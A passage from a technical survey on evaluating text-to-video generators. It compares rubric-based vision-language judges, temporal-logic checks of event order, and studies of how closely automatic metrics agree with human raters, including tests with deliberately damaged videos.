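Questions work best for things that a vision-language model sees reliably, while a detector may be better at counting or locating objects. The VideoArgus evaluator from Zeng and colleagues uses both. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the prompt and writes a rubric before seeing any clip, and every clip generated from that prompt is scored against the same rubric. The criteria therefore can't shift to suit a particular clip, as they can with Video-Bench's questions.

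Each criterion in the rubric has a requirement, a scoring rule from 0 to 10, a list of likely failures, an importance of 1 to 3 and a plan for collecting evidence. The plan lists the tools to run, in order. One tool finds and tracks objects, and others read text in the picture, estimate depth or detect flicker. The vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B answers the plan's questions about anything else and is also used when a tool fails. It then grades the criterion from the evidence and up to 12 frames, but its input leaves out the criterion's importance.

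The program first computes the weighted average of the grades,

B = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is the grade for criterion i and wᵢ its importance. Some criteria are "hard", which means that they have a minimum grade and a cap on the total. If a clip falls below the minimum on any of them, the program takes the lowest cap that applies, κ, and computes

S = ½B + ½ min(B, κ).

Suppose a clip generated from the egg prompt gets everything right except that the lamp goes off first. The invented rubric below has one hard criterion, with a minimum of 5 and a cap of 4.

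| Criterion | Importance | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Man, girl and kitchen table are present | 3 | 9 |
| Three eggs at the start | 2 | 10 |
| The man's apron is red | 2 | 10 |
| The man cracks and the girl stirs | 3 | 9 |
| Egg, fork and lamp in that order (hard) | 3 | 1 |

The weighted average is 97/13, or about 7.5. The grade for the order is below the minimum, so the final score is ½ × 7.5 + ½ × 4, or about 5.7. Counting the share of "yes" answers would have given 4 out of 5.

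Zeng and colleagues compared VideoArgus with the average scores of 15 raters on clips that six generators made from 48 VBench prompts. The rank correlation within each prompt averaged 0.50. It was 0.44 when questions to Qwen replaced all the specialised tools, and 0.16 for VBench's own scores. VBench's correlation was low partly because it measures one property per prompt, while the raters judged the whole clip. When all the clips were pooled, the version without tools did slightly better (0.51 against 0.48). The tools therefore seem to add a little, and most of the gain comes from the written rubric and the vision-language model.

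A rubric for a text-to-video prompt costs about 21 cents to write, and researchers can reuse it for every generator they test.

### Checking the order of events

None of ETVA's ten question categories covers the order of events. It is safer to have the model recognise the events and a program work out their order than to ask the model "Does the man crack the egg before the lamp goes off?", because models often judge order poorly, as the tests with shuffled frames showed.

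One method checks the clip against a list of events. StoryEval, a benchmark of prompts that describe short stories, uses a vision-language model to judge whether the clip completes each event. If the model also outputs the time of each event, a program can compare their order with the prompt's. For example, suppose the lamp goes off at second 2, the man cracks the egg at second 6 and the girl stirs at second 9. Only the cracking and the stirring are in the right order, so the clip gets one of the three pairs of events right.

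Temporal logic can express stricter requirements. It extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as these:

- F p means that p is true now or at some later point.
- p U q means that q becomes true at some point, and that p is true at every point before then.

Let c stand for "the man is cracking an egg", s for "the girl is stirring" and ℓ for "the lamp is on". The signs ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not". A first attempt at the egg prompt is

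F(c ∧ F(s ∧ F ¬ℓ)),

which requires the man to crack an egg, the girl to stir at that point or later, and the lamp to be off at that point or later. To check the formula, a detector or vision-language model decides for each stretch of the clip which of c, s and ℓ are true. Here are two clips in five stretches.

| Stretch | Faithful clip | Clip in which the lamp goes off first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp on | lamp on |
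| 2 | lamp on, man cracks egg | lamp off |
| 3 | lamp on, girl stirs | lamp off, man cracks egg |
| 4 | lamp on | lamp off, girl stirs |
| 5 | lamp off | lamp off |

The faithful clip satisfies the formula, but so does the other one. Once the lamp is off it stays off, so it is still off after the stirring. The formula describes a state, "the lamp is off", while the prompt describes a change. A second condition fixes this:

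F(c ∧ F(s ∧ F ¬ℓ)) ∧ (ℓ U s).

The lamp now has to stay on until the girl starts to stir, so the faithful clip passes and the other fails at stretch 2. A language model that translates prompts into formulas could easily make the same mistake as the first attempt, and the error would not be visible in the score.

The logic is exact, but it works on detections that can be wrong. Each clip requires 15 readings (three facts in each of five stretches). If each reading is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all 15 will be right in 46% of clips. Not every error changes the result, but missing the lamp in stretch 1 would make the faithful clip fail. NeuS-V, an evaluator presented in 2025, reduces this problem by using the detector's confidence in each reading to compute the probability that the clip satisfies the formula.

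A third way to check a process is to look for broken rules. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, give video generators a picture and an instruction, such as to drive a toy car through a maze to a red square. A car that ends up on the square may have driven through a wall. An AI judge therefore grades each clip for completing the task (0, 0.5 or 1) and counts violations of each rule on a checklist. A rule with x violations scores 1/(x + 1), and the final score is the average over the rules multiplied by the completion grade. If a car reaches the square but crosses walls three times, and the clip obeys the other four rules, the average over the rules is (4 + 0.25)/5, or 0.85. The completion grade can't be above 0.5, because the standard for the maze requires the car to stay on the corridor floor throughout, so the final score is at most 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.43. He and colleagues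 also report a strict success rate, which counts only clips with perfect marks on both parts.

The order of events is simpler to check in clips that cut between shots. The evaluator in *UniVBench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a clip at its cuts, matches each shot with the corresponding part of the prompt, and compares the two on subject, action, camera, lighting and other points. A misplaced shot should show up as a mismatch, unless the program that matches shots to text simply pairs each shot with the sentence it fits best. The method can't detect events in the wrong order within a single shot, and the events in the egg prompt would probably all take place in one shot.

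### How many frames the judge sees

Vision-language models usually process only some of a video's frames, so they may miss a brief event that falls between them. VideoArgus samples up to 24 frames at 4 per second, which covers a six-second clip. If it spreads those frames over 15 seconds, they are more than 0.6 seconds apart, about as long as it takes to crack an egg. For criteria that depend on timing, it can sample up to 48 frames at 8 per second.

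He and colleagues use a judge that first checks the clip at 4 frames per second, then rechecks only the suspicious moments at 8 frames per second. It sees only ten frames at a time, because a long series could distract it from a small violation. When comparing pairs of clips, the judge preferred the same clip as people in 73.2% of pairs. Agreement fell to 69.5% with a fixed frame rate and to 68.3% when the judge saw all the frames together.

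### The choice of judge

Replacing the judge made a much larger difference than changing the frames. He et al. kept their method the same and tried four similarly priced models as the judge.

| Judge | Pairs on which it agrees with people |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 59.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% |

Guessing would reach 50%, so the last judge's choices were useless for this purpose. The clips were solutions to visual puzzles, not ordinary text-to-video clips, and the judges were inexpensive models, so the figures don't predict how the same companies' strongest models would do on the egg prompt. But they show that validating an evaluation method with one model doesn't validate it for every other model.

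Cao and colleagues compared 16 vision-language models as judges of whether videos obey physical laws, which is a different question from faithfulness but requires similar attention to events. They gave each model a list of error types refined to suit what it could detect. The rank correlation with human ratings on 100 test clips still ranged from 0.14 for GLM-4.6V to 0.48 for Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning mode on. With 100 clips, such a correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the best and worst models differ reliably, but many models ranked close together don't. Reasoning before answering helped in four of five model families and hurt in the fifth.

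The judges also differed in severity, with some reporting many serious errors in almost every clip and others very few. Cao and colleagues divided them at the median into eight "strict" and eight "lenient" models, but reversed the usual meaning of these labels by calling the models that reported the fewest errors strict. Severity had almost nothing to do with accuracy. The two halves had nearly the same average correlation with human raters, and the half that reported fewer errors included one judge with a correlation of 0.42 and another with 0.16.

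A judge's severity still matters when researchers compare scores from different papers. If one judge answers "yes" whenever a fork is near the bowl and another does so only when stirring is visible, the same generator might score 0.8 in one paper and 0.6 in the other, even if both papers rank the generators in the same order. Cao and colleagues excluded two other models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-8B, from their comparison because the models found no errors in any clip and would have given every generator a perfect score.

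Zeng and colleagues found much less dependence on the judge. When they replaced Qwen3.6-27B with Gemma4-31B and kept the rubrics, the rankings of six generators had an average rank correlation of 0.93. Replacing the model that wrote the rubrics gave 0.91. These results are compatible with the large differences in VGI-Bench because the two studies compared different things. Zeng and colleagues compared rankings of whole generators over many prompts, where random errors cancel out, while He and colleagues compared choices between individual clips. Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes, so a stable ranking isn't necessarily correct.

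Wei and colleagues report that their evaluator, which uses ByteDance's Seed 1.6 as its judge, matched human experts on nearly 85% of a 10% sample of their data. As with agreement between raters, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer was. Some of the authors work at ByteDance, whose Seedance 1.0 Pro ranked first among the text-to-video generators tested. There is no evidence that the judge favoured it, but repeating the ranking with another company's model as the judge would have been a simple check.

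## Validation studies: how closely automatic metrics follow human raters

Published validation studies report very different levels of agreement between automatic metrics and human raters, mostly because of what the researchers average before comparing the two, and partly because of how they chose the clips and raters. When the comparison is between individual clips, older metrics pick the same clip of a pair as human raters only slightly more often than chance. Papers that rank whole generators often report correlations with human ratings above 0.9.

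### The first checks, in 2023

For FETV, Liu and colleagues compared five metrics with the average grades that three graduate students gave each clip for how well it matched the prompt. The table shows the rank correlations (Spearman's rho) for CLIPScore, which averages the similarity between single frames and the prompt, and for UMTScore, whose network processes the video and the text together. The last column shows how closely one student's grades followed another's.

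| Prompts that mention | CLIPScore | UMTScore | One student against another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Quantity | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Camera view | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Speed | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Direction of motion | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Order of events | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| All prompts | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

UMTScore matched human raters most closely in every row. The worst of the five metrics, with 0.11 over all prompts, was an early version of the question method that used the video model Otter. T2VScore also did badly with Otter, so the problem was probably Otter rather than the question method.

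The gap between UMTScore and people is wider than it looks in the table. The last column compares two individuals, while the metrics were compared with an average of three people, which is easier to match because it contains less noise. If two raters correlate at r, the reliability of an average of k raters is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.72 and k = 3, this is 0.88. A fourth student would then correlate with the average of the other three at about √(0.72 × 0.88), or 0.80, compared with 0.43 for UMTScore.

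The row for the order of events doesn't show that UMTScore can detect a wrong order. It covers clips whose prompts mention an order, and a metric can agree with people about many of those clips just by detecting that an object is missing. UMTScore also had an advantage in this test because its network had received extra training on MSR-VTT, a collection of captioned videos, and many of FETV's prompts are captions from that collection's test set. The test included the real videos for those captions as well as generated clips, which probably made it easier for every metric and for the students.

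EvalCrafter, from the same year, reports a similar check. Seven users graded clips from five generators, and Liu and colleagues kept the 1,024 of 8,647 scores they considered most objective and professional. For agreement with the prompt, CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 0.06 with these scores. BLIP-BLEU, which compares software-written captions of the clips with the prompt, reached 0.27.

Average movement between frames had a correlation of −0.43 with people's grades, because users mostly liked clips with slight movement. The researchers therefore used linear regression to choose a weight for each metric so that the weighted sum came as close as possible to people's grades. They fitted the weights on 80% of the samples and tested them on the rest. For motion, the correlation rose from −0.38 for a plain average of the metrics to 0.45, so the regression must have given movement a negative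 weight, which favours nearly still clips even when the prompt asks for fast movement.

For agreement with the prompt, fitting made little difference. The fitted score had a Spearman correlation of 0.323, against 0.319 for the plain average, and its Kendall correlation was slightly lower. If the test samples were a fifth of the 1,024 scores, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07. That is much larger than the gap between 0.323 and 0.319, and it makes CLIPScore's 0.06 compatible with no relation. On consistency over time, one metric alone reached 0.69, and the fitted combination reached 0.57.

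### ETVA's comparison on 1,575 clips

By 2025, researchers could test metrics on much better generators. Guan and colleagues had five people grade 1,575 clips from 15 generators on a scale from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. They compared the grades with scores from six older metrics and from ETVA, their own question-based method. The last column of the table converts Kendall's tau into the share of clip pairs that each metric puts in the same order as people, using (1 + τ)/2 and ignoring ties.

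| Metric | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Pairs ordered as people order them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-BLEU | 0.12 | 0.09 | 54% |
| CLIPScore | 0.14 | 0.10 | 55% |
| UMTScore | 0.24 | 0.18 | 59% |
| ViCLIP | 0.26 | 0.19 | 60% |
| VideoScore | 0.31 | 0.24 | 62% |
| ETVA | 0.58 | 0.47 | 74% |

VideoScore, the best of the older metrics, therefore ordered a random pair of clips correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ETVA did much better, but it still put about one pair in four in the wrong order.

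Some of ETVA's lead may come from how the study collected its ratings. The five people who graded the clips also answered ETVA's questions about them. Someone who has just answered the questions for a prompt may grade the next clip for that prompt by the same list. This would raise the correlation with ETVA but not with CLIPScore or ViCLIP. Unlike FETV's comparison, this one has no row for a human rater, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between 0.58 and 1 a better metric could close.

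The 2026 results are in the same range. VideoArgus reached a rank correlation of 0.50 with human raters within each prompt, and the best judge in VGI-Bench agreed with human raters on 73% of pairs.

### People and AI judges on the same pairs

*UVE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the remaining gap easier to see by giving people and AI judges the same task. It tested 18 general vision-language models on UVE-Bench, a collection of 4,042 judged pairs of clips from eight generators, with a few real videos. Each pair is judged on one of 15 criteria, three of which concern the prompt: whether the clip's appearance, its motion, or the clip as a whole matches it. The judge decides whether the first clip is better, the second is better, both are equally good, or both are equally bad.

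Most of the original pairs had a winner, so a judge that never called a tie would have had an advantage. The four-way test therefore uses 2,411 pairs selected to make the four answers closer to equally common, and random guessing scores 25% on it.

| Judge | Appearance | Motion | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 84.7% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 78.6% | 62.9% | 69.7% |
| InternVL-2.5-78B | 76.6% | 55.6% | 67.7% |
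| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.2% | 62.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% | 57.0% | 58.9% |

Qwen2-VL-72B, the model that answers ETVA's questions, was the best model at judging the whole prompt but scored 18 points below people. Three annotators each judged 50 pairs per criterion, so each human figure is based on 150 answers and has a standard error of about 3 points, or somewhat more because the annotators judged the same pairs. This error is too small to explain the gap.

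The four options require a judge to compare two videos and also to apply a standard for a good match, since it must tell a good tie from a bad one. A judge that always found the winner but never called a tie would get only about half of the balanced pairs right. Some of the judges' errors may therefore be disagreements about the standard, which would matter little for choosing between two generators.

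The reference answers in UVE-Bench are unusually clean because its authors judged the pairs themselves and discarded every pair on which they weren't confident. Three other people then relabelled a sample, and Fleiss's kappa for the whole group was 0.80. In the T2VHE study, trained lab recruits reached an alpha of only 0.24 on text alignment, and the difference is probably due largely to the discarded pairs. On an ordinary set of clips, people would agree with the reference less than 88% of the time, and the automatic judges would presumably do worse too.

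Wang and colleagues also had each model rate clips one at a time, with the score being the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". When one clip in a pair is better, the model gets credit for scoring it higher. On a tie, it gets full credit only if both scores are above a threshold for "good" or both are below one for "bad", and less credit the further they fall on the wrong side. On the whole prompt, Qwen2-VL-72B got 89.0 out of 100, UMTScore 66.4, VBench's alignment score 54.4 and VideoScore 38.9, while random scores get 48.4.

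VideoScore did worse than random numbers, although it was the best of the older metrics in ETVA's comparison. The two studies used different versions of it. The credit for ties could also explain part of the result, because a metric that puts most clips in the middle of its scale loses credit on every tie, even if it orders the other pairs fairly well. A score below the random level therefore does not prove that VideoScore tends to rate the worse clip higher.

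The way researchers use a model also affects its agreement with human raters. The judges did worse when the instructions named the criterion without describing it. Asking Qwen2-VL-7B to write a number from 0 to 100 worked much worse than reading the probability it assigned to "yes". The same model also chose between two clips more accurately when it rated each separately and a program compared the ratings, but the 72-billion-parameter version gained little from this. To check that the judges used the videos, the researchers removed all the frames, and the models then did poorly.

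### The same metric in different studies

The ranking of the older metrics changes from one study to the next. The table gives rank correlations for the first three sets of clips. For UVE-Bench it gives credit out of 100, where scoring at random would get 48. The UVE-Bench figure for ViCLIP is for VBench's alignment score, which presumably uses ViCLIP.

| Metric | FETV, 2023 | EvalCrafter, 2023 | ETVA, 2025 | UVE-Bench, 2025 |
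|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-BLEU | – | 0.27 | 0.12 | – |
| CLIPScore | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.14 | – |
| ViCLIP | – | – | 0.26 | 54 |
| UMTScore | 0.43 | – | 0.24 | 66 |
| VideoScore | – | – | 0.31 | 39 |

BLIP-BLEU followed human ratings much more closely than CLIPScore on EvalCrafter's clips, but slightly less closely on ETVA's. UMTScore followed them less closely than ViCLIP on ETVA's clips and more closely on UVE-Bench. In both FETV and ETVA, the researchers' own metric followed human ratings most closely. The tests may still have been fair, but developers know their own metric best and choose the clips used to compare it, so a result from an independent team is stronger evidence.

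A metric's correlation with people also depends on how much the clips differ from one another. Suppose that the clips' true quality has a standard deviation of v and that the metric adds random errors with a standard deviation of s. Its correlation with true quality is then

r = 1 / √(1 + s²/v²).

If the clips become more alike, v and r both fall, even though the metric makes the same errors. Halving v would reduce UMTScore's correlation on the FETV clips from 0.43 to 0.23 and CLIPScore's from 0.24 to 0.12. On ETVA's clips, their correlations were 0.24 and 0.14. A narrower range of clips is enough to explain why both correlations fell by a little under half, and FETV's real videos would have widened FETV's range. But nobody measured the spread of quality in both collections, and other differences could have had the same effect.

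The same formula makes it risky to compare a correlation of 0.5 on today's generators with one of 0.5 from 2023. Unless generators now fail in new ways, a metric would have to be better to reach 0.5 today than to reach it in 2023.

### Which requirements are easier to check

Both people and AI judges are less accurate on motion than on appearance, but the gap is larger for AI judges. In UVE-Bench, it was 7 points for people and 16 points for Qwen2-VL-72B. Judging motion requires comparing frames, but most of the models in UVE-Bench process each frame separately, which Wang and colleagues suggest is one reason the models are less accurate on motion.

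ETVA's results by category partly fit this explanation. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.75 on prompts that specify a shape, 0.67 on spatial relations and 0.66 on materials, but only 0.47 on actions and 0.44 on camera movement. Colour is the exception, because it should be the easiest requirement but had the lowest correlation, 0.40.

There are at least two possible reasons. Some colour prompts describe a change, such as a leaf turning from green to red, so the judge needs the whole clip. The category is also very small, apparently with about 12 questions, since ETVA's colour score is a multiple of one twelfth for 11 of the 15 generators. Similar arithmetic suggests 17 questions about shape. The highest and lowest correlations both come from a handful of prompts, and a different selection might reverse their order.

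A requirement can also be easy to score because generators differ widely on it. In FETV, UMTScore matched human ratings more closely on quantity (0.53) than on colour (0.42), though counting is harder than recognising a colour. Liu and colleagues suggest that the generators of the time were all fairly good at colour, which left few clear differences to detect. The student raters also agreed with one another more on quantity (0.78 against 0.70), which fits this explanation.

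The students' agreement with one another is a useful baseline for each category. UMTScore's correlation was between 60% and 70% of theirs in all six groups of prompts, and came closest on camera view, where the students agreed least. Researchers who compare correlations across categories without this baseline can blame the metric for a low correlation that a vague question caused.

### VBench's check on four generators

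The high correlations come from comparisons of whole generators. For VBench, Huang and colleagues took clips from LaVie, ModelScope, VideoCrafter and CogVideo and asked annotators which of two clips was better on a given criterion, or whether they were equal. Each criterion had about 100 prompts, with five sets of clips per prompt and six pairs per set, for around 3,000 comparisons. The researchers computed each generator's win ratio from the annotators' answers, counting a tie as half a win, and then again from VBench's scores.

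The annotators received detailed instructions and judged 60 trial samples first. Other annotators and then the researchers checked 20% of the labels, and any batch with more than 10% errors went back for relabelling. These checks catch careless work, but when the researchers also decide what counts as an error, the labels move towards the researchers' own interpretation of the criterion, which the metrics also follow.

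The published correlations between the two sets of win ratios reach 0.99 for some criteria. The paper calls them Spearman correlations, but Spearman's rho can't be 0.99 here. With four generators and no ties, rho equals 1 − Σd²/10. The sum of squared rank differences, Σd², is always even, so rho can only be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on in steps of 0.2. The published value for overall consistency with the prompt, 0.933, is the Pearson correlation of the win ratios. The true rank correlations can be calculated from the win ratios in the paper's supplement. In the table, L stands for LaVie, M for ModelScope, V for VideoCrafter and C for CogVideo.

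| Criterion | Order by VBench | Order by people | Rank correlation | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | L V M C | L M V C | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Several objects | M L V C | M L V C | 1 | 0.99 |
| Human action | L V M C | L M V C | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Colour | L M C V | L C M V | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| Spatial relation | V M L C | V M L C | 1 | 0.98 |
| Scene | L V M C | L M V C | 0.8 | 0.94 |
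| Visual style | L M C V | L M C V | 1 | 1.00 |
| Camera and motion style | L, M and V tied, C | M L V C | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Overall consistency | L M V C | L M V C | 1 | 0.93 |

Four generators can be ranked in 24 ways. One of these orders matches the human ranking exactly, and three more differ from it by one swap of neighbours, which gives a rho of 0.8. A metric that ranked the generators at random would therefore reach 0.8 or more one time in six, so no single row of the table is strong evidence. Together, the rows do show more than luck, because VBench's scores reached 0.8 or more in eight of the nine, while a random metric would be expected to do so in one or two.

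But that doesn't require much skill. People ranked CogVideo last on seven of the nine criteria, often by a wide margin. A metric that could only recognise CogVideo's clips as the worst, and ordered the other three generators at random, would average a rho of 0.6 on these seven criteria and reach 0.8 or more half of the time. A better test would use more generators, of similar quality. With 15 generators, as in the ETVA study, a metric that ranked them at random would reach 0.8 less than once in a thousand tries.

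VBench's low published agreement with human raters on colour is weak evidence about the metric's quality, because the human comparisons gave no reliable ranking of the four generators. Each generator won between 47.9% and 51.4% of its comparisons, so people hardly saw a difference. Even if all the comparisons were independent, each win ratio would have a standard error of up to 1.3 points.

The disagreements on objects, actions and scenes are more informative, because in all three VBench scored VideoCrafter above ModelScope while people rated ModelScope higher. People also rated VideoCrafter's clips much lower on aesthetic quality, with a win ratio of 32% against ModelScope's 63%, and may have marked them down for their looks when the question was only about content. Alternatively, the detectors may have accepted malformed objects that people rejected.

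### VBench-2.0 and newer generators

*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with human raters for HunyuanVideo, CogVideoX-1.5, Sora and Kling 1.6 on 18 harder criteria. Most of the automatic scores come from vision-language models that answer yes/no questions or describe the clip. The labelling took 18 annotators 284 hours. The published correlations for human bodies, creativity and physics range from 0.82 to 0.99, and each is again based on four data points.

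Seven criteria test control over the content, including order. For each one, the table shows the difference in win ratio between two of the generators, CogVideoX-1.5 minus HunyuanVideo, in percentage points. A positive number favours CogVideoX-1.5.

| Criterion | VBench-2.0 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Change of position | −1.3 | −3.3 |
| Change of attribute | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Order of motions | +0.2 | −4.2 |
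| Interaction between two people | +3.6 | −1.1 |
| Long description of a landscape | +3.0 | −5.6 |
| Story in several scenes | +6.8 | +34.9 |
| Camera movement | −0.4 | −5.2 |

The automatic scores and the human raters favoured the same generator on only three of the seven criteria. Some of the differences are within the margin of error, but the raters' preference for HunyuanVideo on motion order and landscapes probably isn't. Zheng and colleagues conclude that their scores match human judgment closely on all criteria, which seems too strong for these seven.

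Counting passes and failures may be part of the problem. Both generators got about 27% of the available marks on the order of motions. If each clip either passes or fails, and the two generators' results are independent, then both clips fail in 53% of pairs and both pass in 7%. That means 60% of pairs would tie on the score, even though people could still see that one clip came closer to the prompt. The same effect appears in the multi-scene stories, where all four generators scored between 10% and 12%, but people gave CogVideoX-1.5 a win ratio of 65% and HunyuanVideo one of 30%.

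A score based on probabilities avoids ties but can also compress the differences between generators. In UVE-Bench, Wang and colleagues used Qwen2-VL-72B to rate the picture quality of four generators. Open-Sora 1.2 scored 63 and HunyuanVideo 85, but people judged Open-Sora's clip better or equally good in only 3% of its comparisons, against 95% for HunyuanVideo. Qwen2-VL-72B also ranked HunyuanVideo slightly ahead of Meta's Movie Gen Video, while people slightly preferred Movie Gen. The two rankings otherwise matched, so Spearman's rho is 0.8.

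### From weak scores on clips to rankings of generators

How many prompts a weak metric needs to rank two generators correctly depends on its accuracy and on the size of the real difference. Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B on every prompt, and a metric gives A the higher score with a probability of 0.6 on each prompt, independently. Over 100 prompts, the probability that the metric favours A more often than B is

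P = Σ C(100, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 51 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 100. The sum is about 0.97. With 25 prompts the probability would be 85%, and with 10 it would be 63%, not counting the cases in which the metric favours each generator five times. This is how a metric with ViCLIP's accuracy on pairs can support a correct leaderboard.

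The example is favourable to the metric because people always prefer A. Let h be the share of prompts on which they do, and let a be the metric's accuracy on each pair. If its errors are random, the metric will favour A on a share of prompts equal to

½ + (2a − 1)(h − ½).

With a = 0.6, the factor 2a − 1 is 0.2, so A's lead on the metric is only a fifth of its lead among human raters. The number of prompts needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of that lead, so the metric needs 25 times as many prompts as people do. Suppose A wins 55% of human comparisons, about the share that Arena's ratings imply for its leader against Kling 4.0 in December 2026. To be 97% sure of putting A first, researchers would need one human judgment on each of about 350 prompts, or the metric's scores on nearly 9,000. At ETVA's 74%, the metric would need about four times as many prompts as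 people do, or roughly 1,500. VBench has around 100 prompts for each criterion and VBench-2.0 about 70. Making five clips per prompt helps less than using five times as many prompts, because the same wording can cause the metric to make the same error on all five clips.

This assumes that the metric's errors are random. If a systematic bias reduces the metric's probability of scoring A higher on each prompt to 0.45, the metric will rank A first about 13% of the time with 100 prompts and less than 0.1% of the time with 1,000.

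On VBench's prompts about camera and motion style, CogVideo's win ratio was 0.13% when clips were scored with ViCLIP, which means that its clip scored below its rival's almost every time. Its win ratio among human raters was 35%. ViCLIP's error was systematic, since random errors would have moved the ratio towards 50%. The error didn't lower the published correlation much because human raters also ranked CogVideo last.

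In FETV, a consistent error in some metrics seems to have changed how they ranked the generators. BLIPScore, which replaces CLIP with a newer image model, correlated better with human ratings of single clips than CLIPScore did (0.32 against 0.24). But neither BLIPScore nor a version of CLIPScore with extra training on videos ranked the four generators as people did, even with 619 prompts. One possible cause is Text2Video-Zero, which builds on an image generator and had never trained on video. The student raters gave its single frames the highest grade of the four, 4.11 out of 5, and its movement by far the lowest, 2.04. Metrics that average over separate frames would probably overrate such a generator on every prompt. UMTScore, which processes the frames together, ranked all four as the students did, though a random order would have a 1 in 24 chance of doing the same.

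## Tests with deliberately damaged videos

A metric's correlation with human ratings reflects how often the metric is wrong, but not which kinds of errors in the videos it misses. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of clips, and their choice depends on a missing object in 90 pairs and on the order of events in the other 10. A metric that catches every missing object and guesses about order will agree with people on about 95 pairs.

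Deliberately damaged videos test separately whether a metric notices missing objects and whether it notices events in the wrong order. Researchers take a video that matches its text, change one thing, and see whether people and metrics prefer the intact version. A metric that recognizes objects but ignores the order of events would score 100% on erased objects and 50%, the chance level, on shuffled events. Because the edit determines the right answer, rather than a vote among raters, the same test also measures how often people are wrong. The test is valid only if the edit is visible and changes nothing else, so researchers have to check both.

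### Ten kinds of damage

For *SLVMEval*, researchers at Tohoku University and LY Corporation started from Vript, a collection of human-made videos divided into short clips with detailed captions. They joined all of a video's captions together to make its prompt. These prompts average about 58,000 characters, or roughly 10,000 words. The videos average 19 minutes, and the longest lasts almost three hours.

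A program then damaged some of the clips in each video, usually five. Four kinds of damage change only how the video looks: lower contrast, lower resolution, a filter that imitates a drawing or painting, and a replaced background. The other six make the video no longer match the text.

Five crowdworkers checked each pair of original and damaged videos. They first chose the better video. The researchers then revealed which one they had damaged, and the workers rated whether the damage had succeeded in all the clips selected for it (A), in only some of them or weakly (B), or in none (C). A pair stayed in the test only if nobody answered C and the A votes outnumbered the B votes. According to the supplement to *SLVMEval*, 2,472 of 4,239 pairs passed. The resulting set contains 3,932 videos, including the originals.

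The table shows how often people and three automatic systems chose the intact version when the damage affected the match with the text.

| Damage | Pairs | People | GPT-5 | CLIPScore | VideoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five consecutive clips moved elsewhere (order of events) | 285 | 87% | 50% | 51% | 46% |
| Five clips removed | 235 | 85% | 51% | 57% | 35% |
| Clips frozen on their middle frame | 333 | 96% | 35% | 52% | 49% |
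| Clips mirrored, so that left becomes right | 236 | 88% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Objects erased | 100 | 87% | 72% | 76% | 66% |
| Objects recoloured | 204 | 97% | 84% | 66% | 34% |

GPT-5 chose the intact version in 86 to 99% of pairs when the damage affected only the look of the video. It judged every pair twice, with the videos' positions swapped, so a preference for the first video can't explain its low scores. Having a smaller model describe both videos and GPT-5 compare the descriptions with the prompt also didn't help when the damage affected order (44%).

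CLIPScore's 51% on order was predictable, since it averages separate frames. It beat GPT-5 by four points on erased objects, but with 100 pairs that lead is well within the margin of error. VideoScore's 34% on colour means little because it has no grade for colour, so the researchers used its grade for visual quality instead.

### What GPT-5 had to go on

GPT-5's lowest score, 35% on frozen motion, is its least informative. GPT-5 can't process every frame of a long video, so a program detected the cuts in each video and passed on only the middle frame of each clip. The researchers froze clips by repeating the middle frame, so the still from a frozen clip was the same, or nearly the same, as the still from the original, and GPT-5 had no motion to judge. That explains a score near 50%, but not 35%. One guess is that freezing a clip changed where the program detected cuts, which gave GPT-5 slightly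 different stills.

The other five kinds of damage are visible in stills. For removed clips, however, GPT-5 and the crowdworkers had different instructions. The workers were told that a video was poor if scenes from the description were missing. GPT-5 was told to check whether the overall scene was right, for example whether the video showed an ocean when the prompt said "ocean", and a video can meet that standard with five clips removed.

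The result on order is more convincing. GPT-5 received the stills in their damaged order, and its instructions named shuffling and time-jumps as faults, so neither the sampling nor the wording explains its score. But matching a long series of stills against 10,000 words is much harder than checking whether a lamp goes off last, so failing at the first task doesn't imply failing at the second.

The filter inflates the human accuracy scores, because it was more likely to remove pairs whose damage people had overlooked. The filter matters less for comparing automatic systems with one another, because their accuracies with and without it were strongly correlated.

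The workers can hardly have watched the videos in full, either. They were paid an average of about 108 yen for each of the 3,793 tasks, roughly six minutes' pay at the Japanese minimum wage, while two average videos last 38 minutes. The player let workers jump to any point, and they had to visit the damaged stretch before they could rate the damage. If the interface showed where that stretch was while they were still choosing between the videos, their task was much easier than GPT-5's. They can't have read 10,000 words in six minutes, so many probably noticed an odd jump in the video and never compared it with the text.

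The videos also differ from what generators produce. They are edited human footage, about 75 times as long as a 15-second generated clip, and their captions were written to describe them. The intact version therefore matches its text almost perfectly, whereas a generated clip may have several faults at once. To test whether this matters, the researchers joined short clips from FETV in pairs and ranked the evaluation systems first on real clips against damaged ones, then on real clips against generated ones. The rank correlation between the two was 0.83. This result is encouraging, but the check covers only overall agreement with the prompt, which the researchers treat as closest to their test with removed clips.

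### Longer videos

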